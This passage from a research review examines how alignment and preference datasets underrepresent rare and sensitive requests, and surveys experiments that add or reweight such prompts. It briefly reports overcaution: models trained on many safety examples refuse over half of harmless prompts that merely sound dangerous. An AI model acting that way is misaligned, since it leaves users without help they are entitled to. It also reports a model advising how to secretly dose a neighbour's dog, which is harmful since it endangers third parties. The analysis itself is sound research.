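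Planning was still scarce in training data two years later. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five open preference datasets common in research: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They had a language model sort the prompts into 12 categories. Code-Preference-Pairs consists entirely of programming. Information seeking was the largest category in the other four, making up 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics made up 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up only 2% to 6% each.

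Djuhera and colleagues call these last four categories underrepresented, but they did not compare the datasets with a usage log. The ChatGPT figures support that claim for editing. United Nations University reports that writing made up 24% of messages by the end of the study period and that about two-thirds of writing tasks involved changing text the user had supplied. Editing therefore made up roughly 16% of messages, several times its share in the datasets. Labeling may explain part of the gap, since Djuhera and colleagues counted some summaries as information seeking.

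Whether a dataset underrepresents role play depends on which users the developer has in mind. Games and role play together made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, so even 2% role play in a dataset would be too much by that standard. But creative writing and role play made up 21% of the Washington Post's sample of WildChat.

Other datasets differ in how personal their content is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied whether human judges prefer answers that agree with the user. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to the site judge the answers. For HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study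 differences in values. The table shows how many of these examples contained each kind of claim, and an example can contain several.

| What the user's claims were about | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 86.4% | 91.7% | 59.4% |
| The user's own actions or work | 63.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| Morals and relations with other people | 18.1% | 12.6% | 30.2% |
| The user's view of themselves | 9.8% | 13.3% | 37.0% |
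| The nature of AI | 8.9% | 6.2% | 2.8% |

Among examples that contained a claim, rather than among all prompts, claims about oneself were nearly four times as common in Community Alignment as in Chatbot Arena. Such a claim may be quite harmless, such as being a slow reader. None of the three datasets used forum votes to choose prompts, so who takes part and what they are asked to do can change the content a great deal without any popularity filter.

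*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that requests from WildChat were more diverse than those in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, a later version of HelpSteer. A more diverse collection is more likely to include sensitive requests, but it may still lack them, as the invented table illustrates.

### Health, relationships, sex and crises

None of these comparisons has separate counts of requests about health, relationships, sex and crises for both a dataset and real use. For health and relationships, figures from several sources allow a rough comparison.

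The medical community r/AskDocs supplies 1.9% of the comparisons in the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, while health makes up just over 5% of real use by OpenAI's count and 10.2% in the Rutgers panel. Counting only r/AskDocs, health's share of the dataset is about a fifth to two-fifths of its share of real use. Its true share of the dataset is probably higher, because people also ask about health in the other communities included. Health is overrepresented in the Chinese dataset COIG-CQIA, where templated medical prompts alone make up 17% of the examples.

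Datasets can greatly overrepresent relationships. The topic comes up in about two-thirds of posts in the Reddit summarisation dataset, while relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

Public posts can also make a private use seem more common than it is. A *Harvard Business Review* article ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. The 1.9% figure suggests otherwise, at least for ChatGPT. People may be more likely to post about finding comfort in a chatbot than about using one to correct their grammar.

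As with unpopular films, many people may at some point make a kind of request that accounts for only a small share of messages. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and nearly half said they had discussed health with it. Health could still make up only 5% or 10% of use, since most of those people will have asked about many other things too.

There is less evidence on sexual requests. The Washington Post's headline described WildChat as "a lot of sex and homework", but the categories Willison lists include homework and not sex. A sample of 458 is also too small to measure rare requests. If 0.2% of requests came from people with violent partners, a sample that size would have a 40% chance of containing none. The audits do not count crisis requests either, so the share of such requests in the datasets cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures on crisis conversations.

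### Telling the causes apart

Popularity is only one possible reason for a gap. Safety filters, privacy and a preference for hard technical prompts can also remove requests, and the finished dataset looks the same whichever was the cause. If requests about suicide appear at a tenth of their expected share, voters may have ignored most of them, or a keyword filter may have deleted nine in ten. The audits can identify a preference for technical prompts and, with good documentation, a safety filter, but they can't isolate the effects of popularity or privacy.

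The prompts themselves show signs of a preference for technical content. Djuhera and colleagues also had a model rate each prompt's difficulty and quality. It rated most prompts as medium or high difficulty, and in four of the five datasets it rated more than 75% as good or excellent quality. None of the five selects prompts mainly by forum votes, so votes can't be the main reason the datasets contain so much mathematics and code.

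Selecting for quality could also remove sensitive requests by accident. The low-rated prompts in HelpSteer lacked context or left the user's intention unclear, as real questions often do. In Kucia and Gawlik's survey, the students' questions averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the generated ones, and a frightened person may write even less clearly. Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best examples in all five datasets, partly by selecting well-written prompts. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and led to better results on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions, so they would not show whether the model had become worse at answering a short, desperate message.

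An analyst can look for a safety filter by comparing a sensitive kind of request with an equally rare one that is not sensitive. If a dataset contains questions about restringing zithers but none about suicide, rarity does not explain the difference. A filter might not explain it either, because people may have been less willing to post about suicide. Documentation sometimes confirms that a filter was used, as it does for the topic filter on suicide in the Reddit summarisation dataset.

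Measuring the effect of popularity alone requires the posts that were not selected. An analyst with a forum's full archive could count the questions on each subject before and after applying the vote threshold. Bai and colleagues came close when they published the number of Zhihu answers left after each filter for COIG-CQIA. But they gave only totals, which don't show whether a question about depression was removed for having too few votes or for containing a forbidden word.

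Privacy is the hardest cause to detect, because it can remove the same requests from both the dataset and the reference. A woman who would never post about her husband on Reddit may also decline to use WildChat, opt out of data sharing and delete her conversations. Her questions are then missing from both, so the ratio between the dataset and the reference looks normal.

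## Training experiments that vary where prompts come from

Audits can show that two datasets differ, but a training experiment is needed to find out whether the difference affects a model. Researchers fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on prompts from different sources and compare the results. However, prompts from different sources usually come with different answers, and either could explain a difference in the results.

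### Filtered and unfiltered forum questions

Zhou and colleagues ran three such comparisons alongside *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style, 2,000 Stack Exchange examples without those filters, and 2,000 wikiHow examples. Each resulting model answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered examples, and significantly higher than the wikiHow model.

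The filtered and unfiltered examples came from the same pool, and popularity was one of the filters, so comparing them is close to a direct test of popularity-biased sampling. The model trained on the filtered examples scored higher. But the filters also selected long, well-liked answers in an impersonal style. The grading instructions favoured detail and reserved the top mark for answers organised with headings or lists. A model trained on long, tidy answers would probably have scored well whichever questions came with them. The test prompts also probably included few rare or private requests, because the researchers wrote most of them and took the rest from popular Reddit posts.

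The wikiHow comparison was meant to isolate the effect of prompt variety, since both sites have good answers but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the sites could have contributed. For example, the wikiHow answers in the main *LIMA* dataset were more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones.

Another test used up to 16 times as much filtered Stack Exchange data, and the grades levelled off. If the larger sets followed the same selection rules, they included less popular questions from the same communities, and adding those questions did little for the average grade. The average could still hide an improvement on rare requests.

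### How LIMA handled unfamiliar prompts

The researchers also read 50 answers from the full-sized *LIMA* model, which has 65 billion parameters. Six failed to do what the prompt asked. For 43 of the prompts, the training data contained something similar in format, such as another request for advice or a letter. The researchers added 13 more unfamiliar prompts to the other seven. Of the answers to these 20 prompts, 20% failed, 35% were acceptable and 45% were excellent.

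Zhou and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model generalises well. But four failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 6% to 44%, so the test could easily have missed a large effect. The prompts were also unfamiliar mainly in format. One was a request for a stand-up routine mocking an electricity company, which is unusual but does not require the model to work out what a person in difficulty needs.

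The model responded safely to 80% of 30 potentially sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It did worst when the bad intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night, the model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. 80% is a respectable result for a model trained on only 13 examples of refusing harmful requests, but the test didn't measure how useful the answers were.

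Two further tests examined what happens when the training data lacks a whole kind of response. *LIMA*'s training data contained no conversations with several turns, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After the researchers added 30 example conversations, a retrained model failed on 1 of 46. Similarly, adding six examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with named sections, greatly improved the model's answers to other structured requests. It could then write a marketing plan with the required headings, although none of the six examples was one. The gaps in the data did cause failures, as Feldman's argument predicts, but they took very few examples to fix, as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis predicts.

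### Trick questions and mainstream questions

Bai and colleagues compared many more sources when they tested their Chinese dataset, COIG-CQIA. They fine-tuned copies of two models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, on one source at a time, and GPT-4o graded the answers to about 200 test prompts. They also trained a third model, Yi-6B, and tested it on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

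| Training data | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Yi-6B on SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 6.9 | Not reported |
| wikiHow | 30.2 | 18.6 | 76.4 |
| Zhihu (question-and-answer site) | 63.7 | 26.5 | 75.8 |
| Prompts about Chinese values | 72.8 | 39.9 | 79.1 |
| Ruozhiba (trick questions) | 83.5 | 42.7 | 81.3 |
| Whole dataset | 68.7 | 41.9 | 81.7 |

Training Qwen2-7B on wikiHow lowered its score for classifying text from 46 to 1 and its score for rewriting text from 53.5 to 5. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of variety in "how to" prompts. The model had probably learned to respond to everything with an article. Narrow training data can therefore make a model worse at the kinds of requests they leave out.

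The Zhihu data, which the researchers filtered by upvotes, had a similar but milder effect. Training on it raised Qwen2-7B's average score by 10 points, mostly through large gains on open-ended tasks such as brainstorming. But the model's score fell from 58.7 to 36.1 on questions with a definite answer and from 44.5 to 37.3 on extracting information from a text. People seldom post extraction tasks on forums, so this pattern is consistent with vote-based data improving performance on common forum requests at the expense of others. However, each task had only about 20 test prompts, and the long, discursive style of Zhihu answers could have caused the losses by itself.

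The best source for Qwen2-7B was Ruozhiba, a forum that values wordplay, which supplied just 240 trick questions. These came from its 500 most upvoted threads, so choosing prompts by popularity does not always produce ordinary ones. That these strange questions did so much better suggests that mainstream questions may leave out something useful.

Neither point carries over easily to rare requests. Ruozhiba's subject is niche, but *RuozhiBench* (2025) describes it as one of the most popular forums on the Chinese internet. Its questions are also unusual in form, not in what the person needs. In one, the writer wonders whether seven out of ten people are water in disguise, because the human body is 70% water. That question is more like the one about driveways and parkways than the one about the contraceptive pill.

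The comparison is also seriously confounded, because GPT-4 wrote the Ruozhiba answers, while ordinary users wrote most of the Zhihu answers. Human reviewers identified the trick in each Ruozhiba question and had GPT-4 try again until it answered correctly. The Ruozhiba model was therefore imitating a leading assistant, and another version of GPT-4 graded it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly* that language models can favour answers like their own, which may have inflated the score.

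Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 rewrite about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in eight styles derived from Ruozhiba, such as counterintuitive thinking, without changing the answers. They then fine-tuned a Llama model on each version and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on the best of the eight styles scored 66.28%, and the one trained on the original questions scored 66.27%. Scores rose in some subjects and fell in others. The trick-question style evidently doesn't improve exam performance in general, but GPT-4's rewrites mostly lacked the cleverness of the Ruozhiba originals, and MMLU doesn't test how a model responds to an odd request.

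The model trained on Ruozhiba beat the one trained on Zhihu by 5.5 points on SafetyBench. A biased judge can't explain this gap, because multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but the amount of training might. The Ruozhiba model was adjusted only about 10 times, over five passes through 240 examples in batches of 128. If the researchers used all 8,837 Zhihu examples, the Zhihu model was adjusted about 350 times and could have moved much further from its starting point. Without a score for Yi-6B before this training, nobody can tell whether the trick questions made it safer or the Zhihu answers made it less safe. Training on GPT-4's answers to 240 random Zhihu questions would have made the comparison much fairer.

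### Votes, shared conversations and stars

Three other experiments varied how developers chose their data. None of them tested rare requests.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes two copies of Llama2-7B trained on conversations from the public dataset of the same name. One was trained on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by user votes, and the other on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations graded by GPT-4, the first scored 5.86 and the second 6.03. The paper attributes the gap to weaker answers from the open models. Using votes to select the better conversations did not make up for that weakness.

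*WildChat* (2024) comes closer to comparing private use with sharing. It trained a Llama-2 model on its logs and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations. The WildChat model won 31% of the comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. Logged conversations were therefore at least as useful as shared ones for the common tasks in MT-Bench, such as writing and coding. But the two collections differ in their answers as well as their prompts, and WildChat's users knew that their conversations would become public.

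The third experiment applied a popularity filter to a single pool, but the pool contained computer code. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub give projects stars, which work much like upvotes. *SantaCoder* (2023) compared two versions of a small programming model, one trained on a large collection of code and the other only on code from projects with at least five stars. The filter lowered the share of programming problems the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three programming languages tested.

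The filter also removed more than 60% of the data, so the filtered model had less to learn from. The developers doubt that this fully explains its worse performance, because it fell behind early in training, before a shortage of data should have mattered much. Training a model on a random sample of the same size would have settled the question. The experiment also tested pretraining on code, where variety may matter more than in fine-tuning.

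### Search systems trained on common queries

Retrieval systems, which find passages that answer a question, allow a cleaner test. Researchers can check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer, so no judge has to assess their style.

Google's Natural Questions dataset consists of real search queries that several users had entered within a short time. It therefore selects for request frequency instead of votes, and excludes queries that only one person typed. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compares a dense retriever trained on this dataset with BM25, an older method that matches words and needs no training. A dense retriever returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

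On Natural Questions, the dense retriever found the answer within its top 20 passages 80.1% of the time, against 64.4% for BM25. The researchers then built EntityQuestions, a test of simple factual questions such as where a little-known person was born. The dense retriever's accuracy dropped to 49.7% on this test, while BM25 reached 72.0%. The dense retriever did well on the most common names, but its accuracy fell quickly for rarer ones. BM25 was less sensitive to rarity because an obscure name is easy to match word for word.

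Rare names were only part of the problem. Sciavolino and colleagues further trained the retriever on one type of question at a time, using names that shared no words with the test names.

| Type of question | Before further training | After further training | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where someone was born | 25.4% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| Where an organisation has its headquarters | 70.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
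| Who created something | 54.1% | 80.0% | 72.6% |

After training on one type of question, the retriever also worked on questions of that type about names that weren't in its training data. Training on a different wording of the same question worked about as well. But training on questions about birthplaces lowered the retriever's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and it remained far behind BM25 on EntityQuestions as a whole.

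If assistants behave similarly, a rare disease in a familiar type of question should give them less trouble than an unfamiliar type of request. They may not, because the retriever was a much simpler system. Sciavolino and colleagues also didn't train a second retriever on randomly chosen queries, so they can't show that the rule about several users caused the failures. A random sample of the same size would have missed most of the rare names too.

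Later retrievers still have this weakness. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* that dense retrievers often struggle with less frequent names, and that supplying outside knowledge about the names improved accuracy, especially on EntityQuestions. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) also lists the problem among the known limits of dense retrievers.

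*With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight retrievers on a large random sample of people, places and things from Wikidata, a public database. Given a related topic, a retriever had to rank the right item among the top 50 of 800. Contriever, a widely used retriever, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Newer retrievers did better but still had consistent blind spots. Adding background text from Wikipedia for the items most at risk of being missed improved all eight retrievers' results on standard tests. The study did not sort items by fame, so the blind spots may have causes other than rarity.

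### When training on famous subjects helps with obscure ones

One experiment does draw popular and random training sets from the same pool. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) used Wikipedia data to rank collections of factual questions by how well known their subjects were. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on the most popular half, the least popular half, a random half or all of the questions. The popular half gave the best results or matched the full set. The random half did slightly worse, and the unpopular half did clearly worse. The popular half still beat the unpopular half when the test included the most obscure subjects.

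In their explanation, a model asked about someone's occupation can either recall facts about that person or ignore the name and guess a common occupation such as "actor". If the training question concerns a famous actor, recall works, and training strengthens the model's attention to the name. If the person is so obscure that the model can recall little about them, guessing "actor" works better, and training strengthens the habit of guessing. That habit then spreads to other questions, including ones that the model could have answered from memory.

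Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets, one about famous subjects and one about obscure ones. Both sets had the same types of question and the same three answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"). The test used only questions with other answers, so guessing one of those three was always wrong. The model trained on famous subjects got 44.5% right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%. The two models did about equally well on the fifth of the test questions with the best-known subjects, and the gap widened as the researchers included questions about more obscure ones.

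This counts against the simple prediction that a random sample should produce better answers about rare things. When a question mainly requires the model to recall a fact, as the one about the pill does, popular training questions may prepare it better than obscure ones. In a simulation, the gap shrank as pretraining went on, so it may be smaller in models that have learned obscure facts more thoroughly. The experiment also measured the fame of the subject rather than votes on the question. All the questions asked for a short fact, so the experiment could not show what happens when the popular set omits a whole kind of request.

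### The experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these experiments trains one model on prompts chosen by votes and another on prompts chosen at random from the same varied pool, with equally good answers for both, and then tests the models on rare requests. Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of user populations, described earlier, kept the starting model and the amount of data the same but did not vary popularity.

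A researcher with a forum's full archive could do it with three training sets of, say, 10,000 questions each.

| Training set | How to choose the questions | Mix of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | Highest scores on the forum | Whatever the votes produce |
| Matched | At random within each topic | Same as the popular set |
| Random | At random from the whole forum | Same as the forum |

The difference between the popular and matched sets would measure the effect of popularity within a topic, and the difference between the matched and random sets would measure the effect of the topics themselves. The same experts or the same model would have to write all the answers, without being told which set each question came from. Otherwise the experiment would have the same flaw as the comparison between Ruozhiba and Zhihu. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results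 vary by chance.

The test requests should come from a source other than the forum, such as a random sample from a usage log, so that they don't share the forum's gaps. Researchers would need to sort them by how common they are and include both sensitive requests and equally rare ones that aren't sensitive. People who know the subject, such as doctors or domestic-violence advisers, would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 20% from one of 15% would take about 900 rare requests per model, or fewer if all the models answered the same ones. By comparison, *LIMA* tested its model on 20 unfamiliar prompts.

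If training on the random set gave clearly better results on rare requests, that would support Feldman's argument over the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, though Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that the popular set could give better results on obscure facts. A fourth training set, with prompts from a usage log and answers by the same writers, would help measure the effect of leaving out questions that people never post on a forum.

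## Experiments that add or reweight rare prompts

If a model handles some requests badly because its alignment data left them out, adding them should improve its answers. Researchers have written examples by hand, generated prompts for parts of a dataset with few examples, given more weight to the groups a model serves worst, and asked people for different kinds of conversation. The targeted behaviour often improved, sometimes with very few examples. But some of these experiments didn't test rare requests, and those that did mostly tested attempts to get help with something harmful rather than requests from people in trouble.

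### Thirty conversations and a few hundred refusals

Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to *LIMA*, writing ten themselves and editing the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. The additions nearly eliminated failures and raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. The retrained model did significantly better in seven of the ten test conversations and tied in the other three. The result shows that a few examples can restore a missing kind of exchange, although ten conversations make a small test. Follow-up questions are also among the most common things users ask, so the experiment did not test a rare kind of exchange.

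Harmful requests are a closer parallel, because ordinary training data contain few of them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) started with 20,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. A model fine-tuned on such data alone gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The researchers then took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and used GPT-3.5 to turn them into instructions and write safe replies, mostly refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to the training data.

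Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples and was substantially lower with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the data. Scores on general tests held steady. But with 2,000 examples, the model was too cautious with more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such prompts. Examples that teach a model to refuse one kind of rare request could therefore make it worse at handling another, such as a plea for help with a violent partner.

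The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. A few examples of a rare request may therefore not cover other ways people phrase it.

### How many examples are enough

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in smaller steps with a Llama 2 model, again starting from 20,000 Alpaca examples. They scored the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). They also compared choosing safety examples at random with choosing only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm.

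| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Harm score, random choice | Harm score, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 250 examples. The balanced method had its largest advantage at 150 examples and almost none at 500, perhaps because 500 randomly chosen examples already cover the categories well.

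Fifty examples, or 0.2% of the data, barely helped. People with violent partners made up the same share in the earlier illustration, so even a perfectly fair sample of 20,000 requests might contain too few of theirs to change the model much. To collect 250, a builder would have to draw about 125,000 requests at random or search for them specifically. The numbers could be quite different for requests that call for help rather than a refusal, since refusals are simple and hardly vary between prompts.

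Studies of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, report similar amounts. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and found that about 1,000 were enough. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reached about the same level of safety with 700 selected examples as with the full set of 40,000.

The training data also has to include harmless examples. Without them, the models in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* gave unsafe answers to 1.3% to 2% of harmful prompts but refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. Adding ordinary requests greatly reduced these refusals, but the rate of unsafe answers rose to between 4% and 7.3%.

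### Which examples help

Adding the same number of safety examples can make a model safer or much less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, took assistants that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on seven ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and translation. They then repeated the training with one safety example for every 100 task examples, taken from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model answered harmful prompts unsafely, averaged over the seven tasks.

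| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random choice | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals, balanced across categories | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals that differed most from the model's own answer | 13.7% | 4.3% |

The researchers attribute the bad result with random BeaverTails data to low-quality examples. Keeping only refusals removed most of the damage, so the answers evidently mattered a lot.

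Another of their tests varied only the prompts. They divided harmful prompts from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts it had answered unsafely made all three models in the study safer than training on those it already refused. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of prompts matters. It also suggests that an example's value depends less on how rare the request is than on whether the model already handles it well. If a model can already answer the question about the contraceptive pill, adding similar questions may achieve little.

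### Filling gaps by design

Safety researchers know which behaviour they want to restore, but for other requests a builder first has to find out what is missing. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, looked for gaps by comparing a model's fine-tuning data with its pretraining text. They turned samples of both into embeddings, projected these onto a plane and estimated how densely the fine-tuning examples covered each area. They then took pretraining texts from the thinly covered areas and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write questions based on them, discard the poor ones and answer the rest. They fine-tuned the original model on the old and new examples together.

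Average scores across eight standard tests rose by 3.8 points for the model OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia. Some of the gain came from having more data. When the researchers cut the combined dataset back to the size of the original, OLMo's gain shrank to 2.1 points, all of it from two tests of science questions. Its score rose by 10.5 points on ARC and from 17.7% to 30.3% on GPQA. The starting GPQA score was below the 25% or so that guessing would get on a four-choice test, so part of that gain may reflect answers in a more usable format.

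Scientific writing was one of the areas missing from the fine-tuning data, so the result fits the prediction, from Feldman's argument, that examples of a missing type help with that type and do little for others. But computer code was also missing, and both programming scores fell slightly.

The eight tests cover exam questions, mathematics, programming, common sense and following instructions, but none samples rare requests. Pretraining text is also an imperfect guide to what people ask. It contains many scientific papers, and questions that nobody dares to post are probably scarce there too.

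Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, looked for rare instructions within existing fine-tuning data. They pooled about 7 million examples and used a language model to label each one with the knowledge and skills it required. They kept every instruction with a label that occurred fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with a label that occurred 200 to 500 times. They also selected instructions that were complex or difficult for a model. This gave about 1.2 million starting points, from which a language model generated harder variations. They also looked for weaknesses in a model trained on the data and generated questions to address them. The final dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, has about 1.5 million instructions.

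A Llama 3 model fine-tuned on this dataset scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 35.3 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges the answers. The same base model scored 14.6 and 8.7 after fine-tuning on WildChat. This comparison is weak evidence about rarity because the new dataset was more than twice as large, was also selected for difficulty, and had different answers. In a better-controlled experiment, Du and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 20,000 instructions that varied in coverage and difficulty, and scores rose with both. As in the gap-filling study, neither AlpacaEval 2.0 nor Arena-Hard was designed to contain rare requests.

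*Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026), which chooses fine-tuning examples for a long-tailed range of concepts, also reports an average over standard abilities such as mathematics and truthfulness. That average could hide a decline on the rarest requests.

### Whether generated prompts resemble the real tail

Prompts written by a language model may reflect that model's idea of an unusual request, which could differ a lot from what people ask. Du and colleagues told their generator to make most of its questions moderately to very difficult. Another step made existing instructions more complex, for example by requiring more steps of reasoning. These methods will probably produce elaborate puzzles rather than the short, confused messages a frightened person might send. Liang and colleagues also found that their examples covered a narrower range after a language model rewrote them.

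A generator can miss a whole category, too, as one did with the academic calendar in Kucia and Gawlik's study of a university chatbot.

The way a method defines "rare" can also exclude some rare prompts. Before selecting rare instructions, Du and colleagues deleted all labels that occurred fewer than 100 times because they considered them noise. Many probably were, but if only 60 of the 7 million examples concerned rare clotting diseases, that label would be deleted, and those examples would be kept only if they met one of the other criteria. The method therefore suited moderately rare requests better than the rarest ones. A label can also be rare in existing datasets but common in real use, or the reverse.

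Generated prompts can still be useful. Bianchi and colleagues used a model to rephrase questions that people had written, so the topics still came from people. Developers could do the same with a small number of real sensitive requests. They would still need other real requests, kept out of training, to test whether the variations helped.

### When additions harm common behaviour

Adding enough rare examples to change a model usually gives them more than their true share of the data. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, 250 examples made up 1.2% of the data, six times the 0.2% share in the illustration. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, refusals were already becoming too frequent by the time the added examples reached 9%.

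Liang and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the amount of new data. Their method worked very well when generated examples amounted to less than 10% of the original dataset, but performance declined as the proportion grew. They suspect the generated examples were of lower quality than the originals. If so, the answers may have contributed more to the decline than the unusual subjects did.

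*M4World* (2026) describes the problem in a model that generates video for driving simulations. Some rare objects appeared in fewer than five training clips. Fine-tuning the whole model on a few rare clips could make its output less varied and weaken its control over ordinary scenes, so the researchers left the main model unchanged and trained a small add-on for each rare object, using half rare clips and half ordinary ones.

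Separate add-ons would be harder to use in an assistant than in a driving simulator. The simulator's user knows which rare object a scene needs, but an assistant would first have to recognise that a request was rare. It might fail to do so, for example by mistaking a plea for help for an attempt to cause harm.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change how much each example counts without adding any. Importance weighting, described earlier, bases the weights on selection probability. Group-robust training bases them on how badly the model is doing. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, across all examples. If p(g) is the share of examples in group g and L(g) is the average loss in that group, this is

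Σ p(g) L(g)

Group-robust training minimises the largest of the group losses instead:

max over g of L(g)

A group with 0.2% of the examples then matters as much as one with 90% if it has the highest loss. In practice, training alternates between giving more weight to groups with a high loss and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss.

The two objectives can favour different models, as in this invented example, where 2% of requests are rare.

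| | Common requests answered badly | Rare requests answered badly | All requests answered badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Model B | 8% | 20% | 8.2% |

If loss follows these failure rates, ordinary training favors A and group-robust training favors B. For every 10,000 requests, B gives 40 fewer bad answers to rare ones and 294 more to common ones. That might be a good trade if the rare requests are about suicide and the common ones are about recipes, but the group-robust objective doesn't weight failures by severity unless developers build that in.

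*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the idea to preference training. It chooses the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible for the group where it is smallest:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the score for answer y to prompt x, and E averages over the group's prompts and the model's answers. KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. *TPO* (2026), a later paper on preference training, explains that the general method prepares a model for the worst possible mixture of the groups.

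*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses another version, which trains for the worst mix of prompts within a set distance ρ of the training data and does not need groups. At ρ = 0.05, up to 5% of the total weight can move from prompts the model handles well to those it handles badly. A type of request that makes up 0.2% of the data could then carry as much as 5.2% of the weight.

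According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on answering questions about European financial rules, group-robust training significantly improves accuracy in the worst-performing group while slightly reducing average accuracy. That describes the method in general, and the reduction for an assistant would depend on its groups. If one group is hard for every model, perhaps because its labels are unreliable, training may keep reducing performance on other groups for little gain.

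Group-robust training also cannot help a group with no examples, because there is no loss to measure. In a broad group, a low average loss can hide failures on rarer requests. As with importance weighting, the extra weight can lose its effect once the model has memorised a group's few examples, even though it may still answer new requests badly.

Measuring error on examples kept out of training helps with the problem of memorisation. *ADAPT* (2025) does this to divide a fixed amount of training among tasks, with an objective that emphasises the tasks the model does worst on. However, its experiments used only the 20 largest of the 76 task types in the source dataset, leaving out the smallest, where such a method might be most useful.

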